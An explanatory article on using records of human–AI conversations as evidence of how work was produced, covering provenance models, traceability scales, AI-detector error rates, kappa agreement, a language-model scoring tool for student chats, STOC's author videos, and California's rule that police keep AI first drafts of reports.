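# Records of human–AI conversations as evidence of how AI-assisted work was produced

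## What a record of human–AI work is and what it can show

A process record is any stored account of how a person and an AI system made a piece of work together: the prompts and replies, the drafts, the edits, the tools the AI ran, and the approvals someone gave. A student may compile one as an appendix of prompts, while chat services and coding tools automatically log each conversation or run. Teachers, courts, employers and regulators are interested in these records because it is hard to tell from a finished text or program who directed the work or whether anyone checked it.

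Take an invented case. A council officer's annual report contains this paragraph:

Mill Lane library lent 41,200 books in 2025, 8 per cent fewer than in 2024. Lending at libraries in towns of similar size fell by about 12 per cent over the same period.

It came from a conversation in which the officer and an AI chatbot took three turns each. The officer asked for a paragraph on the year's lending and typed in two loan totals from the library's system. The chatbot's draft attributed the fall to readers moving to e-books. The officer had no figures on e-books and told the chatbot to drop the explanation. The second draft left it out but added a comparison with libraries in similar towns. The officer replied "good, put that in", and the chatbot returned the paragraph above, but nobody looked up the 12 per cent figure.

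The paragraph states both percentages in the same tone, so someone who has only the paragraph can't tell that the first came from a loan system and the second from a language model that gave no source. The flattering conclusion depends on the second. Nor can they see that the officer struck out the e-book explanation, which was the best piece of judgement the officer showed.

### Traceability, oversight and auditability

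Traceability is how far a reader can follow a part of the finished work back to the step that produced it. In *Stay traceable*, its guidance for researchers, the publisher Frontiers asks for documentation clear enough that someone else can understand what the researcher did, why, and what they verified. It does not ask for the process to be exactly repeatable.

Oversight is a person's actual checking, correcting and deciding during the work. A recorded approval is not itself oversight, because a person can approve something without checking it, as the officer did when they approved the 12 per cent with "good".

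Auditability is how far someone who was not present can reconstruct and test the process from the record. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) applies the word to whole AI systems, where it means the capacity for independent assessment against set standards. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how the system works and decides). The distinction also applies to a single piece of work, because a transcript can be public but contain nothing an auditor could check a number against.

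If the officer saved the transcript, the 12 per cent figure is fully traceable, because the transcript shows that it first appears in the fourth turn. But the figure had no oversight, and it is only partly auditable. An outsider can read the conversation and see that no one asked for a source, but cannot check the loan totals without an export from the library's system, or tell whether the officer rang a colleague between turns. If the officer had instead telephoned the regional library office about every figure, corrected two of them and deleted the chat, there would have been excellent oversight but no traceability. Ratings of real conversations can diverge in the same way. *LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026) reports a student conversation that a language model scored at 100 out of 100 for human direction, 10 for auditability and 0 for traceability.

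None of the three means that the work is correct. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) warns specifically against confusing traceability with truthfulness. An auditor can reconstruct every step of a process that ended in a mistake. Oversight can also fail, because the officer could check a figure against an out-of-date table, and the 12 per cent might be right even without a check.

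### From detecting AI text to documenting AI use

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many institutions asked the narrower question of whether a machine had written a text, and turned to software that estimates the answer from the wording alone. How often this software flags human writing as AI-generated varies widely between products. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), the commercial detector GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and its error rate was no higher for international applicants. But Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT and got false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages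 in Kazakh. The much-quoted false-positive rate of 61.3% for non-native writers of English comes from a 2023 test on 91 essays and, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cautions, may not hold for current systems.

An institution that chooses a good detector and uses it on suitable text can keep false accusations against unaided writers rare. Work that mixes human and AI writing is harder to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rework 642 published abstracts and ran the results through the detectors GPTZero and Pangram. Neither flagged any of the untouched abstracts from 2013–15. When the model had only polished the author's own abstract, the detectors flagged 38% to 80%, depending on the product and the period. When it had written a new abstract from the article, they flagged 84% to 97%. After the team ran the texts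 through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to escape detection, the detectors caught at most about 4% of the AI rewrites.

The polishing prompt asked loosely for better and more human-sounding prose, so the 38–80% figure probably overstates the risk to a student who only wants the commas fixed. Even so, a flag is only evidence that a model affected the wording, and doesn't show whose ideas the text contains or how much the author did. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation of the work.

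Universities have been moving away from AI detectors for practical reasons. Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Its memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), reported that the university had run 148,547 assessments through the tool in one term. If all of them were human-written, an error rate of even 1% would mean about 1,485 false flags. The memo also reported that between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the AI cases before the hearing board ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had brought only detector output. The university's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* now tells staff that the board looks for corroboration across several sources. The University of Waterloo dropped the same detector in September 2025, according to its notice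 *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), and *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reported that South African universities were abandoning detectors or playing them down.

Better detectors would not have reversed this. A perfect detector would correctly flag the library paragraph, but the council would learn nothing from that about the 12 per cent.

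### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), a data model published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, provides a general vocabulary for recording where things come from. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An *activity* occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does, and running software can count as an agent. The model also describes relations between these types, such as an activity using an entity or generating a new one, one entity deriving from another, and one agent acting on behalf of another.

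W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates this with a newspaper chart of crime figures. A blogger suspects an error and traces the chart back through the steps that drew it and grouped the data by region, to a government dataset and a man named Derek at a chart-making company.

The library paragraph fits the same scheme. Its entities are the loan totals, the e-book explanation, the comparison, the two drafts and the final text. Each prompt and reply is an activity. For instance, the chatbot's first reply used the loan totals and generated the first draft. The officer and the chatbot are agents. The chatbot acts on behalf of the officer, who acts on behalf of the council. Under W3C's definition of delegation, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

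In an example from the standard, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, and W3C would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Similarly, an activity generated the rejected e-book explanation and the officer's next turn used it, but the final paragraph does not derive from it. Derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but the first thing must also have influenced the second, and the standard does not specify how to establish that influence. Software can therefore log uses and generations as they happen, but whether a sentence came from a particular suggestion often remains a matter of judgement.

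Xexéo points out that the model also has no ready-made category for human review. To show that the officer verified the loan totals, a record-keeper has to enter the verification as a separate activity, and there would be no such activity to enter for the 12 per cent.

### Five levels of traceability

Xexéo's April 2026 proposal grades how much of the process an outsider could reconstruct. The examples in the right-hand column apply its levels to the library paragraph.

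| Level | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No record of the process | The officer deletes the chat and keeps only the report |
| T1 | Informal notes, too thin for reconstruction | A diary entry: "used chatbot for library paragraph" |
| T2 | Prompts, excerpts or a partial record | An appendix with the opening prompt and the final reply |
| T3 | Full logs, model name or version, dates, intermediate drafts, relevant settings | An export of all six turns with both drafts, the date, the settings and the model version |
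| T4 | Provenance that others can verify independently | The same export, with a digital signature or in a third party's archive |

The step from T2 to T3 matters because the T2 appendix in the table leaves out the middle of the conversation, which contains both the rejected explanation and the careless acceptance. An officer with something to hide could choose the same excerpts.

The proposal has separate scales for human review, from E0 (no revision) to E4 (multi-stage or independent validation), and for control over the process, from C0 (fully human) to C4 (largely autonomous). The comparison sentence in the library record, taken alone, would be rated T3 and E0. It is an open question whether different people would assign the same levels to the same work, and Xexéo asks other researchers to test this. The proposal's own worked example gives reason for doubt, because it rates the article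 itself, which an AI system helped to write, T2 in one place and T3 in another.

### Indicators: counted, compared and judged

An indicator is a figure or rating that someone derives from a process record and uses as a sign of how the work went. The simplest indicators are counts of turns, prompts, or interruptions (times when a person stops the AI in the middle of a task). Counting takes little effort, and two people will get the same number of turns once they agree on what a turn is. The library conversation has six turns and no interruptions. The officer rejected an unsupported claim in one turn and let one in during another, but each adds one to the count.

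Other indicators compare a draft with the final text. Draft reuse, the share of an AI draft that survives in the final version, is one of these. Park and colleagues, who had 135,389 manuscripts both before and after professional editing, used an edit ratio:

edit ratio = (characters deleted + characters added) ÷ characters in the original

An untouched text scores 0, and a heavily rewritten one can score above 1. They preferred this to the usual edit distance, which counts the fewest changes needed to turn one text into the other, so it can miss some of the editor's work. Both measure how much text changed. Suppose the officer had looked up the comparison and found that similar libraries lost 2 per cent, not 12. Correcting the figure would delete one character out of 197, an edit ratio of about 0.005, but it would overturn the paragraph's conclusion.

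The remaining indicators are judged, meaning that a person or a language model (a "model judge") reads the record and rates it. Whether the officer exercised any oversight has to be judged this way, because counting turns can't answer that question. But raters differ. One may read "good, put that in" as a sign of review, while another may read it as approval without review.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers commonly measure how well two raters agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters review 100 AI suggestions that users accepted and mark whether the user checked each one.

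| | Rater B: checked | Rater B: unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: checked** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Rater A: unchecked** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 suggestions out of 100, which sounds respectable. But each of them says "unchecked" four times in five. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on "checked" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and on "unchecked" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, or 68% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

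kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters had each split their labels evenly and still agreed on 80 suggestions, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60. The same raw percentage can therefore reflect quite different levels of agreement beyond chance, especially where one label is rare. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, since two raters who both mistake the officer's "good" for a check still count as agreeing.

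The detectors above are raters too, so kappa can measure their agreement. On the 2023–25 abstracts and their rewrites, Karr and colleagues found a kappa of 0.54 between Pangram and GPTZero, which fell to 0.22 after the humanizer was applied. Each detector then classified about 96% of the AI rewrites as human, so they nearly always agreed on those texts, but kappa discounts almost all of that agreement because it would be expected by chance.

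## Student conversations scored by a language model

Judging whether a student directed the work means reading the conversation, and a teacher with 60 project reports is unlikely to read 60 chat logs as well. LLMography, a prototype web tool that Bousmah built at an engineering school in Morocco, uses a language model to read them instead. He modeled the name on "bibliography", since an LLMography documents the conversation behind a piece of work the way a bibliography lists the books behind it.

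A user pastes in a transcript or a link to a shared chat. The software splits the conversation into turns and sends it to an OpenAI model, with instructions to identify the kind of task, map the interaction, estimate the scores, explain each one in plain language and state what is uncertain. The instructions also tell the model not to claim absolute proof of authorship. The model returns scores from 0 to 100 for prompt quality, human direction, auditability and the traceability of the final output. Up to 20 counts as very weak, 21–40 as weak, 41–60 as moderate, 61–80 as good and 81–100 as strong. It adds a level for AI dependency, a level for privacy risk and one of five labels:

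| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Minimal AI assistance |
| B | AI-assisted, human-directed |
| C | Human–AI co-produced |
| D | AI-dominant production |
| E | Insufficient traceability |

Bousmah gives no formula for the scores and doesn't describe what separates an 80 from a 90, so a great deal depends on how the model interprets "human direction". The tool also works from the conversation alone, so unless the student's final version appears there, the score for final output traceability is a guess about a document the model never received. In the one report that the paper reproduces in detail, the model gave 90 for traceability partly because the transcript included "user approvals", a description that also fits the library officer's "good, put that in".

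### The trial

Nineteen final-year engineering students volunteered conversations from their end-of-study projects. They had used AI to write and format reports, draw software diagrams, debug code and design interfaces. The conversations contain 462 turns; three have a single turn and the longest has 106.

The model labelled 14 conversations C, three B, two A and none D or E. It rated AI dependency as moderate in 15 cases, low in two and high in two, and privacy risk as low in all 19. The table gives Bousmah's averages, with the ranges from his appendix. The last two columns leave out one odd conversation, C09.

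| Score | Mean | Range | Mean without C09 | Range without C09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt quality | 81.9 | 70–95 | 81.8 | 70–95 |
| Human direction | 86.8 | 75–100 | 86.1 | 75–95 |
| Auditability | 72.8 | 10–90 | 76.3 | 60–90 |
| Output traceability | 77.1 | 0–100 | 81.4 | 65–100 |

Bousmah takes the averages to mean that the students generally wrote clear prompts and strongly directed the process. He lists the scores for every conversation, so readers can check how well they support this interpretation.

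### Checking the scores

Teachers would probably care most about the human direction score, but it hardly varies. Seven students got exactly 85, and 15 of the 19 fall in the "strong" band. Perhaps they all steered the AI well, since they were volunteers and a student who had let ChatGPT write the whole report would have had little reason to volunteer. In that case, the trial doesn't show whether the tool would detect such a student.

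The direction scores don't match the labels either. The three conversations labeled B, for human-directed work, average 85.0 for human direction, while the 14 co-produced conversations average 85.6. The student with the lowest direction score, 75, also received label B.

The scores are also less precise than they look. Of the 76 in the appendix, 69 are multiples of five. Eight of the 19 traceability scores are exactly 80, the top of the "good" band, so one more point each would make them "strong".

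Auditability and traceability scores should differ in cases like the library's 12 per cent, but in the trial they are strongly correlated (0.95 even when C09 is excluded). The model seems to have based both scores on one overall assessment of the record's quality.

The shortest conversations have the strangest scores. Here they are next to the longest one:

| Conversation | Task | Turns | Prompt quality | Human direction | Auditability | Traceability | Label |
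|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C07 | Specification for debugging a back end | 1 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 | B |
| C10 | Specification for a technical design | 1 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 100 | A |
| C09 | Guide to a procedure | 1 | 85 | 100 | 10 | 0 | A |
| C05 | Data science report in LaTeX | 106 | 90 | 88 | 72 | 80 | C |

C09 has a traceability score of 0 and the label A, although the scheme has a label, E, for insufficient traceability. The student may have written the guide with almost no help from the AI, in which case A is right, but the zero means "not applicable" and shouldn't be included in an average. Or the transcript may have been too thin to judge, in which case the label should be E and the score of 100 for human direction is unsupported. This confusion can arise because A to D grade the AI's share of the work while E grades the record, and each conversation can have only one label. Excluding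 C09 raises average traceability from "good" to "strong".

C07 and C10, both single-turn conversations, share the highest auditability score in the trial, and C10 has the highest traceability. Yet Bousmah writes that single-turn conversations are less useful for studying collaboration, and that conversations with command outputs, code changes or compilation logs are easier to audit. The three single-turn conversations also average 96.7 for human direction, compared with 84.9 for the other 16. A long, detailed specification is a form of direction, so the high scores have some basis. But a student who sent only one prompt can't have corrected or rejected the AI's answer in the chat, so these transcripts give a teacher almost no evidence of oversight despite their high direction scores.

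### The author's score for his own paper

Bousmah also applied the framework to the conversation with ChatGPT in which he developed the paper. The conversation got a B, with 94 for human direction, 90 for auditability and 92 for traceability. Only four of his 19 students got more than 94 for direction. He also reports scores for human initiative (96) and human oversight (90), which the students' results don't include.

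These scores may be fair, but he gives them without the conversation, so nobody else can repeat the scoring. He had also designed the framework and stood to gain from a good mark. He credits himself with the concept, the name and the slogan, but a chat log can show only that he typed the name before ChatGPT did, not how he arrived at it. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, has a companion prompt that lets users score their own conversations. Anthropic calls those results exploratory and "not a formal assessment".

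Bousmah acknowledges most of the limits. The sample is small, and the students chose to take part. He has not compared the scores with human readers' scores. The model has no access to deleted messages, prompts the student didn't share, use of other AI tools, or offline edits. He also notes that several of the reports mention little checking of outside sources.

### Other attempts to code what users do

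Other researchers have coded far more conversations, mostly by asking the model for smaller judgements. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, logged 142,526 queries that 309 students sent to an AI tutor during a cybersecurity course. Two people read queries in batches of 500 and sorted them by what the student wanted, such as help with a bug, confirmation of an approach, an explanation of a concept or the full solution. After 4,000 queries, they agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. GPT-5.2 then applied the same categories, and the researchers revised its instructions until it agreed with the human labels at 0.82. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they tested each revision on samples from the same 1,500 queries.

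The team then used a statistical model to describe whole conversations. The model grouped conversations of four or more queries by their recurring sequences of query types, which produced two styles. In "reactive" conversations, students mostly pasted in code and error messages and waited for the tutor to find the problem. In "proactive" ones, they came with focused questions or a partial solution. Students asked for the full solution in about 26% of reactive conversations, compared with 12% of proactive ones.

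Tompkins and colleagues also compared the styles with an outcome outside the chat. Students finish each exercise by finding a hidden string of text, so no rater has to judge whether they succeeded. Proactive conversations had an equal or higher completion rate in all nine modules, and the gap grew from under 1 percentage point on introductory material to 14.3 on the most advanced. The researchers acknowledge that stronger students may simply ask better questions, but the categories are still related to completion. LLMography's scores have not yet been compared with an outcome of this kind.

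Anthropic researchers ran 11 yes-or-no classifiers over 9,830 conversations with Claude from a single week. Each classifier checked for one user behaviour, such as questioning the model's reasoning. When Claude produced a document, a program or some other finished item, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. A single score for "human direction" would hide that users gave more direction but less scrutiny in these conversations.

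The framework behind the index lists 24 behaviours, but 13 of them happen outside the chat, including honesty about the AI's role in the work. Anthropic checked that its results were consistent from day to day and across six languages. These checks don't rule out a classifier that repeats the same mistake, and Anthropic reports no comparison between the classifiers and human readers.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a Claude model label about 27,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. For each sign of skilled use, the model had to supply a short quotation or paraphrase and the turn where it occurred. A reader can look up the turn and disagree with the label, which is hard to do when the model gives only a numerical score.

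Their main finding is that a conversation can look smooth and still contain failures. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, compared with 24% of the least skilled users'. Skilled users took on harder tasks and objected when something went wrong, so more of their failures were visible. The least skilled users let most failures pass without comment.

Potts and Sudhof describe no human check of the skill labels, and one of their findings suggests that a model judge can easily overrate a prompt. Over 4,000 of the transcripts used variants of an image-generation prompt that had gone viral in 2023, and the model rated 98% of these users as moderately skilled. A student who copies a good prompt from the internet might well get a high prompt quality score in the same way.

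### How far raters agree

Agreement between models and people depends heavily on what they are labelling. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), GPT-4o categorised students' messages and ChatGPT's replies, and its agreement with human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.75 to 0.91. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) covers 17,407 messages to chatbots built by educators, and *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) includes a check on the topics of people's requests for advice. The label closest to human direction comes from *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), in which three people and a model decided whether a user's message was collaborative or directive.

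| Source | What the raters labelled | Kappa, people with each other | Kappa, model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tompkins and colleagues | What a student asks the tutor for | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* | Messages to educators' chatbots | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | Topic of a request | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Collaborative or directive message | 0.51 | 0.27 |

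The 0.51 is a Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for three or more raters. These studies differ in tasks, models and sample sizes, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the drop in the last one is large. People can usually agree that a student is asking for a bug fix, but find it much harder to agree on the spirit in which someone gives an instruction. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with student–AI sessions, where coders needed long discussions to tell a student who was really confused from one who was frustrated and wanted the answer.

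A more capable model than the one in *Rating the Pitch* might match the human majority better, but it would not remove the disagreement among the human raters. That disagreement suggests that the category itself is vague. Human direction may be easier to judge over a whole conversation than in a single message, but nobody has shown this for LLMography, and it would be rash to assume it on this evidence.

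### Comparing the chat with the submission

A teacher usually has the finished work as well as the chat, and the two can give very different impressions. In *What the submission does not show*, Kontorovich and Wallach (2026) studied 23 first-year students on a linear algebra course in Israel. The students had to solve some homework problems with an AI chatbot and hand in screenshots of the complete dialogue. The 59 conversations contained 429 mathematical prompts, and each conversation came with a submitted solution. Students asked for an explanation in 43% of the prompts, an evaluation of their own idea in 28%, and a solution in 26%.

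In 53 of the 59 cases, the student copied the AI's answer or revised it only slightly. But in 30 of the conversations, the students mainly asked for explanations or had the AI check their ideas, and 27 of those also ended in a solution close to the AI's. Someone who saw only the solutions would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone had handed the work over. One student, Hanna, asked what two terms meant and tested her own conjecture before she adopted the AI's proof, but her submission shows neither step.

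So the transcripts prevented an unfair inference about some students. But Kontorovich and Wallach caution that a prompt doesn't prove why a student wrote it. A student who asks for a term to be explained may be trying to follow the argument, but may equally be obeying the assignment's instructions or looking for a few more sentences to hand in. The log doesn't show what the student thought between prompts, or whether she opened the textbook. The students also knew that their teacher would read the chats. Most of them probably weren't writing for the teacher's benefit, since so many openly asked for solutions, but the researchers can't rule it out. Students would be more tempted to do so if a direction score counted towards the mark.

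One researcher led the comparison of chats with submissions, and the other independently coded about 40% of the material, with a kappa of 0.70 for their agreement. "Final output traceability" calls for this comparison, which LLMography's model cannot make. The comparison can be laborious. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) notes that AI-written code was scattered across students' chats, so a rater had to read the whole history to judge how much of that code had ended up in the program.

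### How to validate the scores

A proper test of LLMography would start with written definitions of what a conversation must contain to earn each band. Two or more people would then score a few hundred transcripts without seeing the model's scores or each other's. The sample should include students who didn't volunteer, and enough poor conversations to cover the bottom of the scale.

Raw agreement would be a poor measure here, because a rater who labelled every transcript C without reading it would have matched the tool on 14 of the 19 labels (74%), but with a kappa of 0. For the score bands, weighted kappa is more suitable than ordinary kappa because it treats a disagreement between "good" and "strong" as smaller than one between "weak" and "strong".

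*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* sensibly tests whether the model disagrees with each person more than the two people disagree with each other. The comparison has to cover each score and label separately. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a classifier that sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing had substantial agreement with human labels overall, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled "expressing" belonged there. If label D, which marks students who let the AI dominate, were that unreliable, about two in three of the students given it would be mislabelled. The researchers should also set aside some human-scored transcripts until they have finished adjusting the model's instructions.

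Next, they should score the same transcript repeatedly. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports a reliability coefficient for a range of model-scored measures, where 1 means perfect consistency. For the average length of a user's messages, the coefficient was 0.96 or higher with each of three models. For the points where a conversation speeds up, which a model has to interpret, it was 0.35 with one of them, but averaging repeated runs raised it to 0.68. LLMography should probably report an average and a spread too, especially because so many scores are near the edge of a band.

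Scores can be consistent and still wrong, so the study also needs transcripts with known defects. The library conversation could be edited for this purpose. Removing the turn in which the officer rejects the e-book explanation should lower the score for human direction. Adding a turn in which the officer asks for the source of the 12 per cent and gets a checkable one should raise the score for auditability. Adding polite sentences that contain no decision to the first prompt should not change any score, and cutting the middle of the chat should not raise any. Comparing the original with each edited version is useful because the right direction of change is known in advance, even where people would disagree about the right score.

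None of this covers the work students did outside the chat. To study that work, the researchers would need the final documents and some way to observe students working. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) built its categories from students' activity logs, screen recordings, and recordings of students thinking aloud. Collecting this much data for every student would be far too expensive, but a few dozen cases would give some idea of how often a high or low direction score is misleading.

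Until someone does this, a teacher can reasonably use an LLMography report to decide which parts of a conversation to read. A grade or a misconduct case shouldn't depend on the numbers.

### Asking the author to explain the work

Instead of scoring the conversation, a teacher could ask the student about the work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a version of this for its 2027 edition. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and that such authors might not be able to answer basic questions at the conference. The organisers allow AI in research and writing, and the *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantive use. The organisers don't ask for prompts or chat logs, but every submission needs a video in which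 an author explains it.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. At least one listed author must present it and be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but not to generate the presentation itself. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

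STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, which comes to between 555 and 830 hours of video. If each video is watched once, that is about six to eight hours for each of the 99 programme committee members, but reviewers don't have to watch them. The policy document describes the paper as the main thing under evaluation, while the video instructions allow a reviewer to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, so authors could reasonably wonder how much the video counts.

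A recorded talk is also weaker than a conversation because nobody can interrupt it with questions. STOC is concerned about authors who can't answer questions, but such an author could have an AI write a clear script and rehearse it until it sounds natural. Ten minutes of live discussion would be harder to fake, though arranging it for 1,665 papers would take a lot of work. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help.

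An author's explanation is also evidence of something different from a process record. It can show that the author understands the work now, but not whether they had the idea or spent a week studying a proof that an AI wrote. The difference may not matter much to a conference that wants good talks or a teacher who wants students to learn linear algebra. Hanna might have explained her copied proof well. In the library case, one question about the 12 per cent would have exposed the problem faster than any score, provided the officer remembered where the figure came from and admitted it.

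People don't always report their AI use accurately. In the end-of-course survey by Tompkins and colleagues, 16 of the 309 students said they had never used the AI tutor, although the system had logged conversations with every one of them.

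## Police reports and the law that keeps the AI's first draft

A police officer may have to defend a report in court months after writing it, and a defence lawyer can ask which sentences came from an AI system. Officers who used Draft One, the most popular AI tool for writing police reports, often had to answer from memory because the software discarded its draft. Since 1 January 2026, California has required police to keep the AI's first draft, so a reviewer can compare it with the report the officer signed.

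Axon makes Draft One. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes Axon as the largest provider of body-worn cameras to US police. Many departments can therefore add AI drafting to a system they already use for their recordings.

### From body camera to report

When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can ask for a draft five minutes later. They select one or more recordings, enter the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and choose a length between about 200 and 800 words. A language model then turns the transcript into a narrative, in the first person unless the department prefers the third.

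The model gets the audio but not the video, so the transcript contains only what people said aloud. Where a necessary detail is missing, the draft has a gap in square brackets marked "INSERT". The officer fills the gaps, corrects mistakes and adds what they saw. They then type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and are willing to testify to its accuracy, and copy the text into the department's records system. Until then the draft exists only in a browser tab, and before Axon changed the product, no copy of the AI's version remained once the officer closed the tab. Departments with Axon's own records system submit the report there without copying it, but Draft One didn't keep the original for them either.

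Departments can turn on two checks that push officers to read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that the officer read closely enough to notice them. The other requires the officer to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer with a 400-word draft and a 10% threshold could comply by moving a 40-word passage from the top to the bottom.

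An officer can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks for a signature. Unless an administrator changes the default, someone in a newly created role can read the transcript and generate a draft but can't play the recording.

Some of the mistakes are easy to catch. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) retells a case from Heber City, Utah, in which AI report-writing software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a September 2024 memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about a more plausible mistake, a Draft One report that placed an officer at a scene where the officer had not been. The prosecutors stopped accepting AI-assisted narratives.

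Editing doesn't reliably remove plausible errors. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) covers beginners who edited AI-written descriptions of visual material for blind and low-vision audiences. Most left some subtle errors in place, particularly errors about where things were. Police officers have the advantage of having been at the scene, but that may not help them much in checking a suspect's exact words.

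### What the logs held

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on police reports, emails, procurement documents, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found two kinds of exportable log, one for each report and one for each user. Together, the logs recorded three Draft One events: an officer requesting a draft, an officer signing the acknowledgement, and someone changing the settings. Neither kind included any of the draft's text.

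The logs were also hard to search. EFF found no way to export a list of all officers who had used Draft One, or of all reports that had started as AI drafts. An auditor would have had to open each user's log separately, which could mean thousands of logs in a large department. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't produce a list because the reports were "not searchable".

The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could find its AI-assisted reports, which the audit software couldn't do, because it required officers to end each one with a disclosure that named the product. A member of staff searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The count depends on officers leaving the disclosure in, and according to Axon's guide, they can delete automatic headers and footers.

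In 2024, a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-generated reports. An Axon representative first replied that there was no filter for them. The company then explained that it tracked these reports internally, and it exported the data.

EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether, but its description of the logs matches Axon's own manual, which still lists the same three events. Access has improved since then, with a newsletter from Axon (2025) announcing usage reports that departments can run themselves. These show the number of drafts each user has generated and the number of police reports submitted or copied. A police chief can see from them who uses the tool and how often, but not what the AI wrote.

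### Why Axon did not store the drafts

Axon's product manager for generative AI said at a recorded roundtable that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. If a draft exists, a defence lawyer may be entitled to ask for it.

A colleague defended the design by comparing it to a word processor, where an officer doesn't have to save every version of a report. The point is fair for ordinary drafts, but the officer wrote all of those, so deleting them leaves no doubt about authorship. EFF replied that Draft One involves two parties, and that the text Axon sends the officer and the text the officer edits could count as two records.

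EFF also pointed out that an officer whose testimony contradicts their report could blame the AI, and that nobody could easily disprove it. Without the AI's draft, an honest officer who overlooked a real AI error also has no way to prove that the AI made it.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. It created California's Penal Code section 13663, which requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on AI-assisted reports. Under the section:

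- The report must name each AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The notice can go on each page or in the body of the text.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. "First draft" means the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence".
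- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage behind the report.

An AI draft doesn't count as an officer's statement, which presumably makes it harder for a lawyer to present the AI's wording as an earlier, contradictory account by the officer.

The law applies to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It therefore seems to exclude spell-checkers, which worried the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), a police union advocacy group. It may also exclude a general chatbot that drafts a report from an officer's typed notes.

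### Only the first draft

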